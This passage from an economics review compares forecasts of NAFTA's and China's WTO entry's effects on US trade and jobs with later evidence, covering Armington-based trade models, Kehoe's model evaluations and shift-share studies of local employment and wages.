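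Hufbauer and Rosen argued that most Chinese goods would replace goods from other countries. They calculated that imports from China in 1997 were $10.1 billion higher than they would have been if China's market share had stayed constant, and that $7.6 billion of this had displaced other foreign suppliers. The other $2.5 billion displaced American production, equivalent to about 32,500 jobs at Scott's multiplier. They also criticized economists who dismissed the risk of import surges. The agreement let the United States restrict surges of Chinese goods for 12 years after China's entry, with special rules for textiles and clothing until the end of 2008. The government could choose to use these safeguards if the forecasts were wrong.

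### China's growth and China's entry

The studies disagreed partly because they estimated different things.

| Study | Main result | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. International Trade Commission, tariffs | GDP and wages change by less than 0.05% | How would 1998 have looked if China had already cut its tariffs? |
| U.S. International Trade Commission, quotas | China supplies over 30% of apparel imports by 2010 | What happens to market shares if quotas on China end? |
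| Scott, 1999 | 607,000 jobs lost by 2002 | How many jobs does a growing deficit eliminate if recent trends continue? |
| Scott, 2000 | 817,000 jobs lost by 2010 | What if the Commission's one-time changes happened every year? |
| Hufbauer and Rosen | Exports up $5.4 billion, imports up $4.7 billion | How much does WTO entry change trade if Congress approves permanent normal trade relations? |

The U.S. International Trade Commission explicitly separated the effect of the tariff cuts from the rest of China's growth. China's economy had grown by more than 11 percent a year from 1990 to 1997, and whole industries were moving there from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Commission expected China's growth and trade to keep changing whether or not the country joined the WTO, but it wrote that China's "past and expected future rates of growth are not relevant" to estimating the effect of the tariff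 cuts. This was correct for the question it had received, but a worker in a shoe factory had to compete with all Chinese shoes, whatever had caused their numbers to rise.

By Hufbauer and Rosen's figures, US goods imports from China rose by $9.4 billion in 1997 alone, about twice the one-time increase they expected from WTO entry. Similarly, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, a delay in China's entry mattered little economically because the country was growing quickly outside the WTO.

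Some opponents of the agreement also saw this distinction. In *PNTR with China*, another Economic Policy Institute paper, Faux wrote that the deficit with China was certain to keep growing whether or not Congress approved the deal. He concluded that the United States should keep the annual review as leverage. He also argued that the agreement would encourage American companies to build factories in China and ship the goods home. If he was right, the agreement caused some of China's later export growth in a way that a simulation of tariff cuts would miss. The Commission discussed investment rules but did not include their effect in its main estimates.

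Scott noticed that Chinese exports were moving beyond toys, shoes and clothing into electronics, another change that a model fitted to 1998 data could easily fail to capture. US imports of phone equipment from China had risen by 72 percent in four years. In the Commission's simulation, American output of electronic equipment fell by only 0.1 percent.

Supporters sometimes cited the official study as evidence about short-run effects, which it had not covered. The Committee for Economic Development's *The Case for Permanent Normal Trade Relations with China* (2000), a statement from a business-led policy group, included a projection that China's share of world trade would rise from 3 to 10 percent over roughly two decades. The group presented this as an opportunity for American exporters. It expected worker dislocation to be small and cited the Commission's finding that the effects would be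 "positive, but minor". The group described these effects as short-term, but the Commission had said that its results did not reflect the short run, when displaced workers would be looking for new jobs.

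## The size and industry pattern of the trade change

Any error in a trade forecast carries over to the job-loss forecast based on it. If a modeler expects imports to rise by 5 percent and they rise by 50 percent, the estimate of displaced workers will be roughly ten times too small, even if the model's labor assumptions are all correct. The trade predictions in the NAFTA and China forecasts therefore need to be checked first.

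### From a tariff cut to a change in imports

Most of the CGE models determined imports with a formula that the economist Paul Armington proposed in 1969. In its simplest version, buyers combine imports *M* and home goods *D* into a total *C*:

*C = (a·Mʳ + b·Dʳ)¹ᐟʳ*

The weights *a* and *b* stand for how much buyers want each version, and the modeler sets them during calibration. The Armington elasticity is *s = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*. Buyers who want the most for their money will then choose

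*M ÷ D = [(a ÷ b) × home price ÷ (foreign price × (1 + t))]ˢ*

where *t* is the tariff. In words, the ratio of imports to home goods depends on tastes and on relative prices, and the elasticity controls how strongly it responds to prices. If prices before tariffs stay the same, cutting the tariff from *t₀* to *t₁* multiplies the ratio by *[(1 + t₀) ÷ (1 + t₁)]ˢ*.

According to Arnold (2003), in *The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade and GDP*, a sequel to the 1993 review, the average US tariff on Mexican goods fell from 2.07 percent in 1993 to 0.18 percent in 2001. With an elasticity of 3, the formula gives

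*(1.0207 ÷ 1.0018)³ ≈ 1.058*

so imports from Mexico rise by about 5.8 percent relative to American goods. An elasticity of 8 would give 16 percent. In fact, the value of imports from Mexico more than tripled between late 1993 and the third quarter of 2000. The full models also included quotas, incomes and links between industries, but a small tariff cut and a modest elasticity could never have produced growth on that scale.

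### The NAFTA models against the record

In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003), Kehoe tested three of the most prominent NAFTA models and concluded that they had "drastically underestimated" the agreement's effect on North American trade. The three were the model that Stern and colleagues used, a model of Canada by Cox and Harris, and Horacio Sobarzo's model of Mexico, which Kehoe had worked on himself. In a 2014 keynote address, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe said that the correlations between predicted and actual changes by industry averaged about zero.

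Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* shows how far the predicted totals fell short. The table gives percentage changes in each country's total trade relative to its GDP. Its last column comes from a model that Shikher built afterward.

| | Actual, 1989–2008 | Stern and colleagues | Roland-Holst and co-authors | Shikher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exports | 39.2 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| US imports | 46.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
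| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 50.8 | 11.1 | 130.4 |
| Mexican imports | 64.2 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 58.3 |
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 45.4 |
| Canadian imports | 58.2 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 37.1 |

Stern and colleagues predicted about half the growth in Mexico's imports and two-fifths of the growth in its exports, but less than a tenth of the growth in American and Canadian trade. Roland-Holst and co-authors, who had forecast unusually large gains in US GDP, also expected far too little trade.

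The US rows make the models look worse than they were because they cover trade with every country. The 46 percent rise in US imports includes the surge in Chinese goods after 2001, which a NAFTA model should not be expected to predict.

The industry results are harder to excuse. Sobarzo's model predicted that Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada would fall relative to Mexican GDP in nine of 21 industries. By 2009 they had fallen only in petroleum. The model predicted that chemical imports would fall by 2.7 percent on this measure, but they rose by 218.5 percent. The correlation between predicted and actual growth, weighted by trade, was −0.12. In industries where Sobarzo expected imports to grow 10 points faster than in others, they grew about 8 points slower on average. Since Mexico's imports are largely American exports, reversing the model's ranking would have given a slightly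 better prediction of which US industries would gain customers.

The forecasts for Mexican exports to the United States mattered more to American workers who feared for their jobs. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, compare the changes in Mexico's share of US imports that Stern and colleagues' model predicted with the actual changes from 1989 to 2008. In textiles, the model predicted a 15 percent increase, and the actual increase was 292 percent. In machinery, the figures were 42 and 141 percent. In nonmetallic minerals, which include pottery, the model predicted that Mexico's share would fall by 24 percent, but it rose by 31 percent. Mexico can gain share from other foreign suppliers, so these figures don't translate directly into American job losses. But a displacement forecast based on the model's predictions would have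 started from the wrong list of industries.

### Products that countries barely traded

Kehoe and colleagues asked whether newer models had fixed the problem. They took the standard Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) model, set tariffs between partner countries to zero, and compared the results with what happened after four later agreements: US–Australia, US–Chile, China–Chile, and China–New Zealand. This gave eight trade flows, one in each direction for each pair. They ran the model after the fact, so its results were not forecasts published in advance.

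The average correlation between the model's predicted industry changes and the actual ones was zero. The highest was 0.27, for US exports to Australia, and the lowest was −0.36, for Chinese exports to New Zealand. A much simpler rule averaged 0.49 and did better than the model on all eight trade flows, though only slightly on Chilean exports to China (0.07 against 0.04).

The rule uses no tariffs, wages or production data. For each pair of countries:

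1. List every product that one country sold to the other before the agreement, from the smallest value of trade to the largest.
2. Starting with the smallest, mark products until they add up to 10 percent of total trade. These are the little-traded products.
3. Calculate what share of each industry's trade these products make up.
4. Predict that industries with a higher share will grow faster.

When products are ranked from least to most traded, the first 10 percent of trade can include most of them. In 1989, more than 1,300 of roughly 1,850 product categories made up the bottom tenth of Canada's exports to Mexico, while six made up the top tenth.

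The Armington formula shows why the standard models miss growth in these products. A modeler who sees almost no Mexican sales of a product gives the Mexican version a weight close to zero, so any tariff cut multiplies tiny sales by a number slightly above one. Kehoe explained that this amounts to measuring what a country is good at making by what it already sells while the barriers are still in place. But sales may be tiny because of the barriers. A firm has to find customers and distributors before it can export, and a tariff may leave too little profit to cover the cost of finding them. When the tariff is removed, the firm enters the market or expands from a very small base, and its sales can multiply.

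Mexican exports to Canada fit this explanation. Between 1992 and 2006, exports of little-traded products grew 206 percent more than GDP, while exports of other products grew only 56 percent more, according to Kehoe and colleagues. For Mexican exports to Canada, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with actual growth by industry.

A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation between industries unexplained. The rule can also fail badly in a single industry. A version that predicts amounts as well as rankings predicted that Mexico's leather imports would grow by 246 percent, but they grew by 60 percent. Individual products vary even more. US exports of scissors and blades to Mexico rose by 175 percent, while those of wrenches and spanners fell by 6 percent. Trade in little-traded products also tends to grow quickly when a country's economy grows rapidly without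 any trade agreement. The rule is therefore useful for guessing where trade will grow, but it can't show how much of the growth an agreement caused.

### How much of the growth NAFTA caused

These forecasts were conditional, so their defenders can object to scoring them against all the growth in North American trade. The evidence on the size of the shock gives this objection considerable support.

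Arnold built a statistical model of US-Mexican trade for the CBO and ran it with and without NAFTA. He estimated that 85 percent of the growth in US exports to Mexico between 1993 and 2001, and 91 percent of the growth in imports, would have happened without the agreement. He also estimated that in 2001 NAFTA raised exports by 11.3 percent, or $10.3 billion, and imports by 7.7 percent, or $9.4 billion.

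The Armington formula's 5.8 percent is therefore fairly close to Arnold's estimate of NAFTA's effect on imports, but it would have been a very poor prediction of how much Americans would buy from Mexico.

The peso crisis accounts for part of the difference. Between the last quarter of 1994 and the first quarter of 1995, the peso lost a third of its real value, which made Mexican goods cheaper everywhere. From 1994 to 1995, Mexico's exports to the United States rose by 28 percent, while its exports to the rest of the world rose by 46 percent. Research by the economist Anne Krueger, as summarized by the USITC, also supports this explanation. Mexico's share of US imports rose by four percentage points between 1992 and 1998, but the gains in each industry had little to do with the size of that industry's NAFTA tariff preference. Mexico's share of imports in countries outside NAFTA rose almost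 as much.

Arnold may have underestimated NAFTA's effect on trade. To simulate a world without the agreement, he used the actual exchange rate and both countries' actual output. If NAFTA encouraged investors to build factories that raised Mexican output, his method counts the extra trade as growth that would have happened anyway. He also considered it difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate the investment that NAFTA attracted from the investment that followed Mexico's earlier reforms.

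Outside events can also make a sound model's forecast of the industry pattern wrong. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe 2014) reports how the model of Spain's entry into the European Community performed. Entry coincided with a tax reform in 1986. With only the policy changes included, the model's predictions for consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual changes. When the evaluators added the other shocks that hit Spain that year, the correlation rose to 0.94. For government revenues, where the reform was the main influence, the correlation was 0.99 with the policy changes alone. A model can therefore be useful even if one of its forecasts has a correlation near zero with the outcome, but the policy-only price forecast was still no basis for deciding which households needed help.

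### Newer models on old data

Shikher tested whether a better model could have forecast NAFTA's effects from 1989 data. He replaced the Armington assumption with an approach that Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum published in 2002. In that approach, each industry contains many goods, countries differ in how efficiently they make each one, and buyers choose the cheapest supplier once trade costs are included. A tariff cut can therefore move the whole market for a good from one country to another.

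Across 32 industry trade flows, the changes in import shares predicted by Shikher's model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes, compared with 0.31 for Stern and colleagues' model. The typical size of the predicted changes was also about right, at 42.8 percent against an actual 35.9 percent. Much of the accuracy in size came from a high value for the parameter that plays the role of the Armington elasticity, which did little to improve the industry pattern. Shikher used 8.28, while Stern and colleagues used about 3. When he lowered his value to 3, the average predicted change fell to 9.9 percent, but the correlation fell only to 0.87.

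Stern and colleagues' figures for non-tariff barriers contributed more to the errors in the predicted industry pattern. Shikher had better estimates, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these date from 1999 to 2001, several years after NAFTA took effect. A forecaster in 1993 could not have used them or the theory behind Shikher's model.

Fox and colleagues also ran the GTAP model on NAFTA and found a correlation of 0.86, which seems to contradict the same model's average correlation of zero on the later agreements. However, both the agreements and the tests were different. Fox and colleagues used eight broad industries and pooled flows between different countries, so correctly predicting that Mexico would gain more of the American market than Canada would improved a model's score. Kehoe and colleagues looked within each pair of countries, at up to 42 industries. A pooled score can also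 depend heavily on a few large changes. Without Mexico's textile exports to the United States, the correlation for Shikher's model drops from 0.95 to about 0.85, which is still high.

Both NAFTA tests left out trade between Canada and Mexico, which is about 1 percent of NAFTA trade and which none of the models could explain. That choice makes a large difference to the verdict on another new model, by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro (2015). They also built on Eaton and Kortum's work, added links between industries and estimated a separate elasticity for each one. Kehoe and colleagues scored its predictions of NAFTA's effects against the little-traded-products rule:

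| Exports | Caliendo and Parro | Little-traded-products rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Mexico | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| United States to Canada | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Canada to United States | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Mexico to United States | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Canada to Mexico | −0.46 | 0.25 |
| Mexico to Canada | −0.68 | 0.83 |
| Average | −0.01 | 0.33 |

Without the two flows between Canada and Mexico, the averages are 0.27 for the model and 0.24 for the rule, so the two perform about equally well. But the model still fails on Mexican exports to the United States, the flow that matters most for the displacement of American workers. Removing the links between industries barely changed the model's scores, even though economists usually cite those links as a main reason for using such large models.

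Shikher's model fits the data closely, but it attributes the whole change in Mexico's share of American imports to the removal of trade barriers, which leaves almost no role for the peso or Mexico's own reforms. If Arnold is even roughly right about those influences, the model fits partly because it exaggerates NAFTA's effect. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates. Newer models seem better at predicting the size of trade changes, but the evidence that they can predict which industries will be affected is mixed.

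### Imports from China

The gap between forecast and outcome was far larger for China. The main official study estimated that China's tariff cuts would raise US imports from China by 6.9 percent. According to Census Bureau figures, those imports rose from $102 billion in 2001 to $321 billion in 2007, an increase of more than 200 percent.

Scott's first forecast, which extended recent trends, did much better on trade. He expected the US goods deficit with China to reach nearly $104 billion in 2002, and it was $103 billion. This was partly luck, because he overestimated imports and exports by about $5 billion each, and the errors offset each other. His second forecast instead assumed that imports would grow every year by the official study's 6.9 percent. That put them at about $169 billion in 2010, but they were $365 billion. The trend was a better guide than the model to how much competition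 American factories would face, although it didn't show how much of that competition came from WTO entry.

The official study held most of China's own development fixed. Productivity growth lowers the foreign price in the Armington formula, and this can easily outweigh the effect of tariff changes. If productivity gains make Chinese goods 5 percent cheaper every year relative to American ones, then with an elasticity of 3 the ratio of imports to home goods rises by about 150 percent after six years, even if tariffs don't change. Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang (2012), in *Creative Accounting or Creative Destruction?*, estimated that productivity in existing Chinese manufacturing firms, measured by value added, grew by almost 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007. Rising wages absorbed some of this gain, so prices fell by less. Kehoe had already concluded from the NAFTA models that forecasters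 needed to account for changes in productivity.

A second cause was the end of the yearly vote on China's tariff status. The actual tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed, so a model that simulates only changes in tariffs would leave out this policy change. But a company deciding whether to build an export factory, or to move its orders to a Chinese supplier, had to consider the much higher tariffs that would apply if Congress revoked normal trade relations. If the chance of that was 10 percent each year, the chance over five years was 41 percent. Many companies would reasonably have waited until permanent normal trade relations removed the risk.

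In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) modeled such decisions and estimated that the reduced threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. They found that the reduced threat benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. Hufbauer and Rosen, by contrast, had expected imports from China to grow by about the same amount regardless of how Congress voted.

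Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, studied how the same policy change affected jobs. For each industry, they calculated the gap between the normal tariff and the one that would have applied after a revocation. Comparing industries before and after the change, they found that those with larger gaps had more growth in imports from China and larger declines in American employment. They found no similar pattern in the European Union, which had not changed its policy toward China. This makes it less likely that the same industries were declining everywhere.

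Pierce and Schott compare industries that were more and less exposed to the policy change, so their estimate would miss anything that affected all of them equally. US manufacturing employment fell by 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007, and the comparison does not show that the policy caused that whole decline. Still, the forecasters overlooked a policy change large enough to affect employment, even though members of Congress had debated it.

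Trade imbalances were the third omission. Kehoe and colleagues explain that CGE modelers usually fix each country's overall trade balance in advance, and the model calculates only how it is divided among partners and industries. In the official China study, a wider US deficit with China was therefore offset by better balances with other countries. But China's current account surplus, a broad measure of its trade balance, grew from a little over 1 percent of its GDP in 2001 to about 10 percent in 2007, and the US goods deficit with China tripled. China's exports grew much more than its imports, so American exporters did not get the new orders they would have needed to hire workers as quickly as factories competing with imports laid them off.

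## Job and wage outcomes by place

More than a decade after the forecasts, economists began to measure local effects by comparing places that had faced a lot of new import competition with places that had faced little. They found substantial job and wage losses in the most exposed places. The evidence is stronger for China than for NAFTA. Forecasters had published few local predictions to compare with these findings.

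### Measuring a place's exposure

No agency records how many imports compete with the products of a particular town. Researchers estimate the number with a shift-share design, which gives each place a shock equal to national industry changes weighted by the place's industry mix. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, did this for 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They took the growth in US imports from China in each industry and divided it among the zones according to where the industry's workers were. They then added up each zone's amounts and divided by its total employment:

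*exposure = sum over industries of [(local jobs in industry ÷ national jobs in industry) × growth in imports] ÷ all local jobs*

Suppose an invented commuting zone has 50,000 workers, 10,000 of them in factories:

| Industry | Local jobs | National jobs | Growth in imports | Imports assigned to the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 4,000 | 400,000 | $8 billion | $80 million |
| Electronics | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $30 billion | $30 million |
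| Food processing | 5,000 | 1,500,000 | $0.3 billion | $1 million |
| Everything else | 40,000 | – | none | 0 |
| Total | 50,000 | | | $111 million |

The zone's exposure is $111 million divided by 50,000 workers, or $2,220 per worker. That is close to the real median for 2000 to 2007, $2,110 at a ten-year rate. Furniture accounts for almost three-quarters of the exposure but 8 percent of the jobs.

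A second zone of the same size, whose 10,000 factory workers all process food, would have an exposure of $40 per worker. In the real data, too, manufacturing's share of local employment explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Researchers can therefore compare two places that differ in exposure but depend equally on factories, so a general decline of manufacturing would hurt both.

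The calculation treats all furniture factories alike, so it will overstate a zone's exposure if the local factory makes hotel furniture to order while its competitors make cheap tables. Comparing zones also gives only a relative effect, the difference in outcomes between more and less exposed places, not a national total.

### Wages after NAFTA

In *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2010, revised 2012), McLaren and Hakobyan used census samples from 1990 and 2000 that covered 10.3 million workers in 543 areas. They measured each area's exposure by averaging the 1990 US tariffs on Mexican goods that NAFTA would remove, giving more weight to industries with many local workers and to those in which Mexico was already a strong exporter. They took Mexico's exports into account because a high tariff protects no one if Mexico would not sell the product anyway.

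The resulting local tariff averaged about 1 percent, ranging from 0.09 percent in Washington, D.C., to 4.74 percent in three Georgia counties. Most of the other highly exposed areas were in the Carolinas and southern Virginia. McLaren and Hakobyan then estimated separately how wage growth depended on where people lived and on which industry they worked in, controlling for age, education and other characteristics.

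Workers who had not finished high school did worst. In the most exposed places, their wages grew by up to 8 percentage points less over the decade than those of similar workers in places with no tariff protection to lose. In the most exposed industries, the gap was 16 points. Hakobyan and McLaren re-estimated these effects in a preliminary follow-up, *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA* (2018). The table applies the new estimates to a place that lost a local tariff of 4 percent and an industry that lost a tariff of 8 percent, both near the top of the range.

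| Education | Wage growth in the exposed place (percentage points) | Wage growth in the exposed industry (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | −8.5 | −16.9 |
| High-school graduate | −3.7 | −9.7 |
| Some college | −6.2 | −11.3 |
| College graduate | −3.7 (not statistically significant) | −2.4 (not statistically significant) |

McLaren and Hakobyan concluded that college graduates were mostly unharmed. This is reasonable for the industry effect. But the estimated local effect is as large for college graduates as for high-school graduates, though less precise, so a local loss remains possible.

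The local effect reached people whose jobs faced no foreign competition. When McLaren and Hakobyan looked only at service workers, the local estimates were almost the same. Their example is a waitress in a town that makes shoes and clothing. Her pay suffers because laid-off factory workers look for jobs like hers. Counting only the jobs in industries that compete with imports would leave out workers like her.

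The local estimate is less trustworthy than the industry one, partly because it is a small difference between two very large numbers. For high-school dropouts in a place with a 4 percent local tariff, the 2012 version attributes a 41-point increase in wage growth to the expectation of tariff cuts, possibly because workers left early and labor became scarce, and a 48-point decrease to the cuts themselves. The net loss of about 7 points is statistically precise, but the two components seem implausibly large. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2022) also points out that the 1990 tariffs and the later cuts were almost perfectly correlated. Separating their effects depends on the few industries that still had tariffs in 2000.

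The local result also changes with the measure of exposure. When McLaren and Hakobyan used the growth in Mexico's share of imports instead of tariffs, the local effect nearly disappeared, at less than 2 points even in the most exposed place. The industry effect remained, with dropouts' wage growth 11 points lower in an industry where Mexico's share of imports rose by 10 points. An earlier draft, *Looking for Local Labor-Market Effects of the NAFTA* (McLaren and Hakobyan, 2011), had reported only modest local effects but a strong industry effect. They later noted that the net local effect was much smaller without the weighting for Mexico's export strengths. The weighting makes economic sense, but the industry finding did not depend on it.

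In a follow-up paper, Hakobyan and McLaren found that wages also grew more slowly in the US places and industries that gained better access to the Mexican market when Mexico removed tariffs on American goods. The pattern held for every group except college graduates, and it persisted after they accounted for the US tariff cuts and China's exports to Mexico. They tentatively suggest that lower Mexican tariffs made it cheaper to ship American parts to Mexico for assembly. If they are right, some of the exports that forecasters counted as a source of American jobs were part of moving production abroad.

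### Jobs after NAFTA

McLaren and Hakobyan found no clear effect on employment. Among high-school dropouts, the chance of being unemployed rose by only about 0.3 percentage points more in a highly exposed place than in an average one. But the census does not follow the same people over time, so someone who lost a job in a textile town and moved before 2000 appears as a resident of the new town.

Choi and colleagues used annual job counts from employers' records for 2,924 counties with 98 percent of the US population. They measured exposure almost exactly as McLaren and Hakobyan had and compared the most exposed quarter of counties with the least exposed quarter. The average local tariff in 1990 was 7.7 percent in the most exposed quarter and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

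By 2000, employment in the most exposed counties had fallen by roughly 4 to 7 percent relative to the least exposed, or 1.8 to 3.4 jobs for every 100 working-age residents. The estimate depends mainly on whether the comparison accounts for differences in education, since counties with few college graduates may have lost jobs in the 1990s for other reasons. Almost all the losses through 1997 were in manufacturing.

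The timing supports the conclusion that NAFTA caused the losses. Employment in the more and less exposed counties followed similar paths from the mid-1980s to 1993, and a gap began to open in 1994. The gap hardly changed when Choi and colleagues allowed for competition from China, the end of clothing quotas, or state policies such as welfare reform. They also considered the peso crisis, which made all Mexican goods cheaper. If the devaluation had caused the losses, counties that competed with Mexican exports should have suffered whether or not tariffs had protected them. When they added a measure of that competition that left out tariffs, their results barely changed.

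The break is less clean with commuting zones instead of counties. Exposed zones had been gaining jobs relative to others before 1994, and that trend appears to reverse with NAFTA. This still points to a change in the mid-1990s, but the size of the loss depends on how long the earlier growth would have lasted without NAFTA.

Tariffs also fell faster than many supporters had expected. In September 1993 the Clinton administration released a letter in which 283 economists, including 12 Nobel laureates, called predictions of an exodus of jobs to Mexico "without basis". According to Choi and colleagues, the economists argued in part that the tariff cuts would be too gradual to cause job losses. But half of all US tariffs on Mexican goods went to zero in the first year, and the cuts were mostly complete within two. Forecasters who relied on slow tariff cuts to give workers time to retire or change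 jobs were therefore wrong about both the policy and its effects.

The people who lost out were already among the poorer Americans. The most exposed counties had the lowest incomes and the fewest college graduates before NAFTA, and many were in the South. Choi and colleagues found that accounting for cheaper inputs and new exports made little difference to these counties' estimated losses, because NAFTA mostly helped and hurt the same industries.

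The apparent conflict with McLaren and Hakobyan's employment results probably comes from differences in the data. Choi and colleagues counted jobs each year by the employer's location, while the census recorded whether residents were working at two dates ten years apart. The annual county data are better for determining whether exposed places lost jobs.

### Places that competed with China

Autor and colleagues could not measure the damage from Chinese competition just by comparing US import growth with changes in local employment. Furniture imports can rise because Chinese factories have improved or because Americans want more furniture. In the second case, American furniture makers may also hire, which would hide the damage.

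To isolate the part due to China, they used an instrument, a variable that predicts US imports but should not otherwise affect American jobs. They worked in four steps:

1. Measure the growth of China's sales, industry by industry, to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland.
2. Divide that growth among US commuting zones using employment from ten years earlier, before employers could have reacted to the competition.
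3. Use the result to predict each zone's exposure to imports from China.
4. Compare changes in jobs and wages across zones with the predicted exposure instead of the actual exposure.

An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowers manufacturing employment by an estimated 0.17 percent of the working-age population without the instrument and 0.60 percent with it. About a quarter of the difference comes from correcting errors in the employment data, and the rest from removing the influence of American demand. The main result therefore depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid.

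The table gives the effects of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker. From 2000 to 2007, that was roughly the gap between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th. The employment rows are in percentage points of the working-age population. "College" means any education beyond high school.

| Outcome | Everyone | College | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
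| Working elsewhere | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.76% | −0.76% | −0.81% |

Manufacturing job losses were about the same for people with and without a college education, but those without one also lost about as many jobs outside manufacturing as in it. Autor and colleagues suggest that shrinking factories reduced demand for local services such as transportation, construction and retail. In total, the employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points for people without a college education and by 0.42 points for people with one.

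The two invented zones differ by $2,180 per worker. By these estimates, the furniture zone's employment rate would fall by about 1.7 points more than the food-processing zone's, and its average weekly earnings would fall by about 1.7 percent more.

Average pay in manufacturing did not change measurably, while pay in other local industries fell by 0.76 percent, a pattern that a simple model of trade would not predict. The manufacturing figure is probably misleading, because the lowest-paid workers may have lost their jobs first, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Much of the adjustment came through people being out of work, which the full-employment assumption rules out. Almost three-quarters of the fall in employment consisted of people who were no longer looking for a job, so the unemployment rate alone would have understated the damage.

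Some workers who lost their jobs moved onto disability benefits. The share of working-age people who received Social Security Disability Insurance rose by 0.08 percentage points for each $1,000 of imports per worker, about a tenth of the fall in employment. Disability payments per person in exposed zones rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers displaced by imports. Most recipients keep disability benefits until they retire or die, so this was an expensive way to support workers who had lost a job.

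### Objections to the China estimates

American manufacturing was declining before China became a major exporter, so the exposed zones might have lost factories anyway. Autor and colleagues tested this by checking whether the zones more exposed after 1990 had also lost more manufacturing jobs in earlier decades. In a simple version of their model, $1,000 of exposure was associated with a loss of 0.75 percentage points of manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The same calculation gave a loss of 0.13 points for the 1980s, which was not statistically significant, and a gain of 0.43 points for the 1970s. A long, steady decline in the exposed zones therefore can't explain the result. The test is reassuring but not conclusive, because the gain in the 1970s shows that these zones had not always followed the same trend as the others.

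Another concern is that demand may have moved together across rich countries. If Germany and America both had housing booms, Chinese sales of building materials would have risen in both for reasons unrelated to China's factories. When Autor and colleagues dropped steel, flat glass and cement, the estimate fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. It was 0.51 without clothing, shoes and textiles, where China was dominant. They also obtained similar results when they replaced the instrument with a measure of China's exports relative to America's in the same foreign markets, which removes the buyers' demand.

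Computers are a special case because their prices were falling quickly as the technology improved. Cheaper components could have both increased computer imports in every rich country and changed employment at American computer makers, and the instrument would not correct for this. The dollar value of imports is also a poor measure of competition when each dollar buys much more computing power every year. San Jose, the center of the American computer industry, was among the most exposed large commuting zones, so the industry could in principle have strongly influenced the results. If falling computer prices had produced the estimated job losses, leaving computers out should have reduced the estimate, but it rose from 0.60 to 0.68. This answers the concern well for manufacturing jobs, although the check does not cover wages or disability benefits.

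Automation is harder to rule out. If furniture makers in all rich countries were replacing workers with machines while China was beginning to export furniture, furniture towns would lose jobs for both reasons, but a shift-share design would attribute all the losses to China. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that they could not exclude this. They found that zones with more routine jobs, which are easier to automate, lost more manufacturing employment. But controlling for those jobs, and for jobs that companies could move abroad, barely changed the estimated effect of imports, from 0.54 to 0.56.

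Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, set out the conditions under which such a design is valid. They proved that the estimate from the 722 zones is numerically identical to one from a comparison of industries, in which each industry's outcome is the average for the places that depend on it most. The design therefore requires that the industries in which China's exports surged were otherwise on the same path as the rest, but not that the towns that make furniture resemble the towns that process food. It also requires many industries with largely independent shocks, and a few industries must not dominate the comparison.

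Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift take a rival approach, in which the design is valid if each place's industry mix is as good as random. Borusyak and colleagues consider this hard to defend for China, because any unmeasured trend in an industry, including automation, would affect the places that specialize in it. Their own condition is easier to meet, since automation causes no bias if it was unrelated to the growth of China's exports across industries. They examined the data from the 2013 study and found evidence that this condition holds. The evidence covers only measured industry characteristics, but it considerably weakens the claim that the result merely reflects which industries each town happened to have. Pierce and Schott's study of the end of the yearly tariff votes, which used a different source of variation, supports the same conclusion.

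Even if the estimates are right on average, they are less precise than economists first thought. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed this with a placebo test. They kept the real employment changes and industry mixes of the 722 commuting zones but replaced the industry shocks with random numbers, which could not have affected anyone's job. They repeated this 30,000 times. In a standard test, about 5 percent of these samples should show a statistically significant effect by chance. With the usual method, which allows for similarities between zones in the same state, 38 percent showed one for overall employment and 45 percent for manufacturing employment.

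A furniture town in North Carolina and another in Mississippi both compete with Chinese furniture, and both also suffer when wood prices rise or Americans buy fewer houses. A method that treats the two towns as independent because they are in different states counts the same evidence twice. Adão and colleagues developed a correction that groups the evidence by industry rather than by state.

The correction made the China study's ranges of uncertainty 23 to 66 percent wider, but the effects remained statistically significant. The original range for manufacturing employment was a loss of about 0.40 to 0.79 percentage points for each $1,000 of imports per worker. Widening it by 66 percent gives roughly 0.27 to 0.92. Chinese competition clearly reduced manufacturing employment in exposed zones, but the largest plausible effect is more than three times the smallest. Choi and colleagues applied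 the same correction to their NAFTA results, which also held up.

### Forecasts against outcomes

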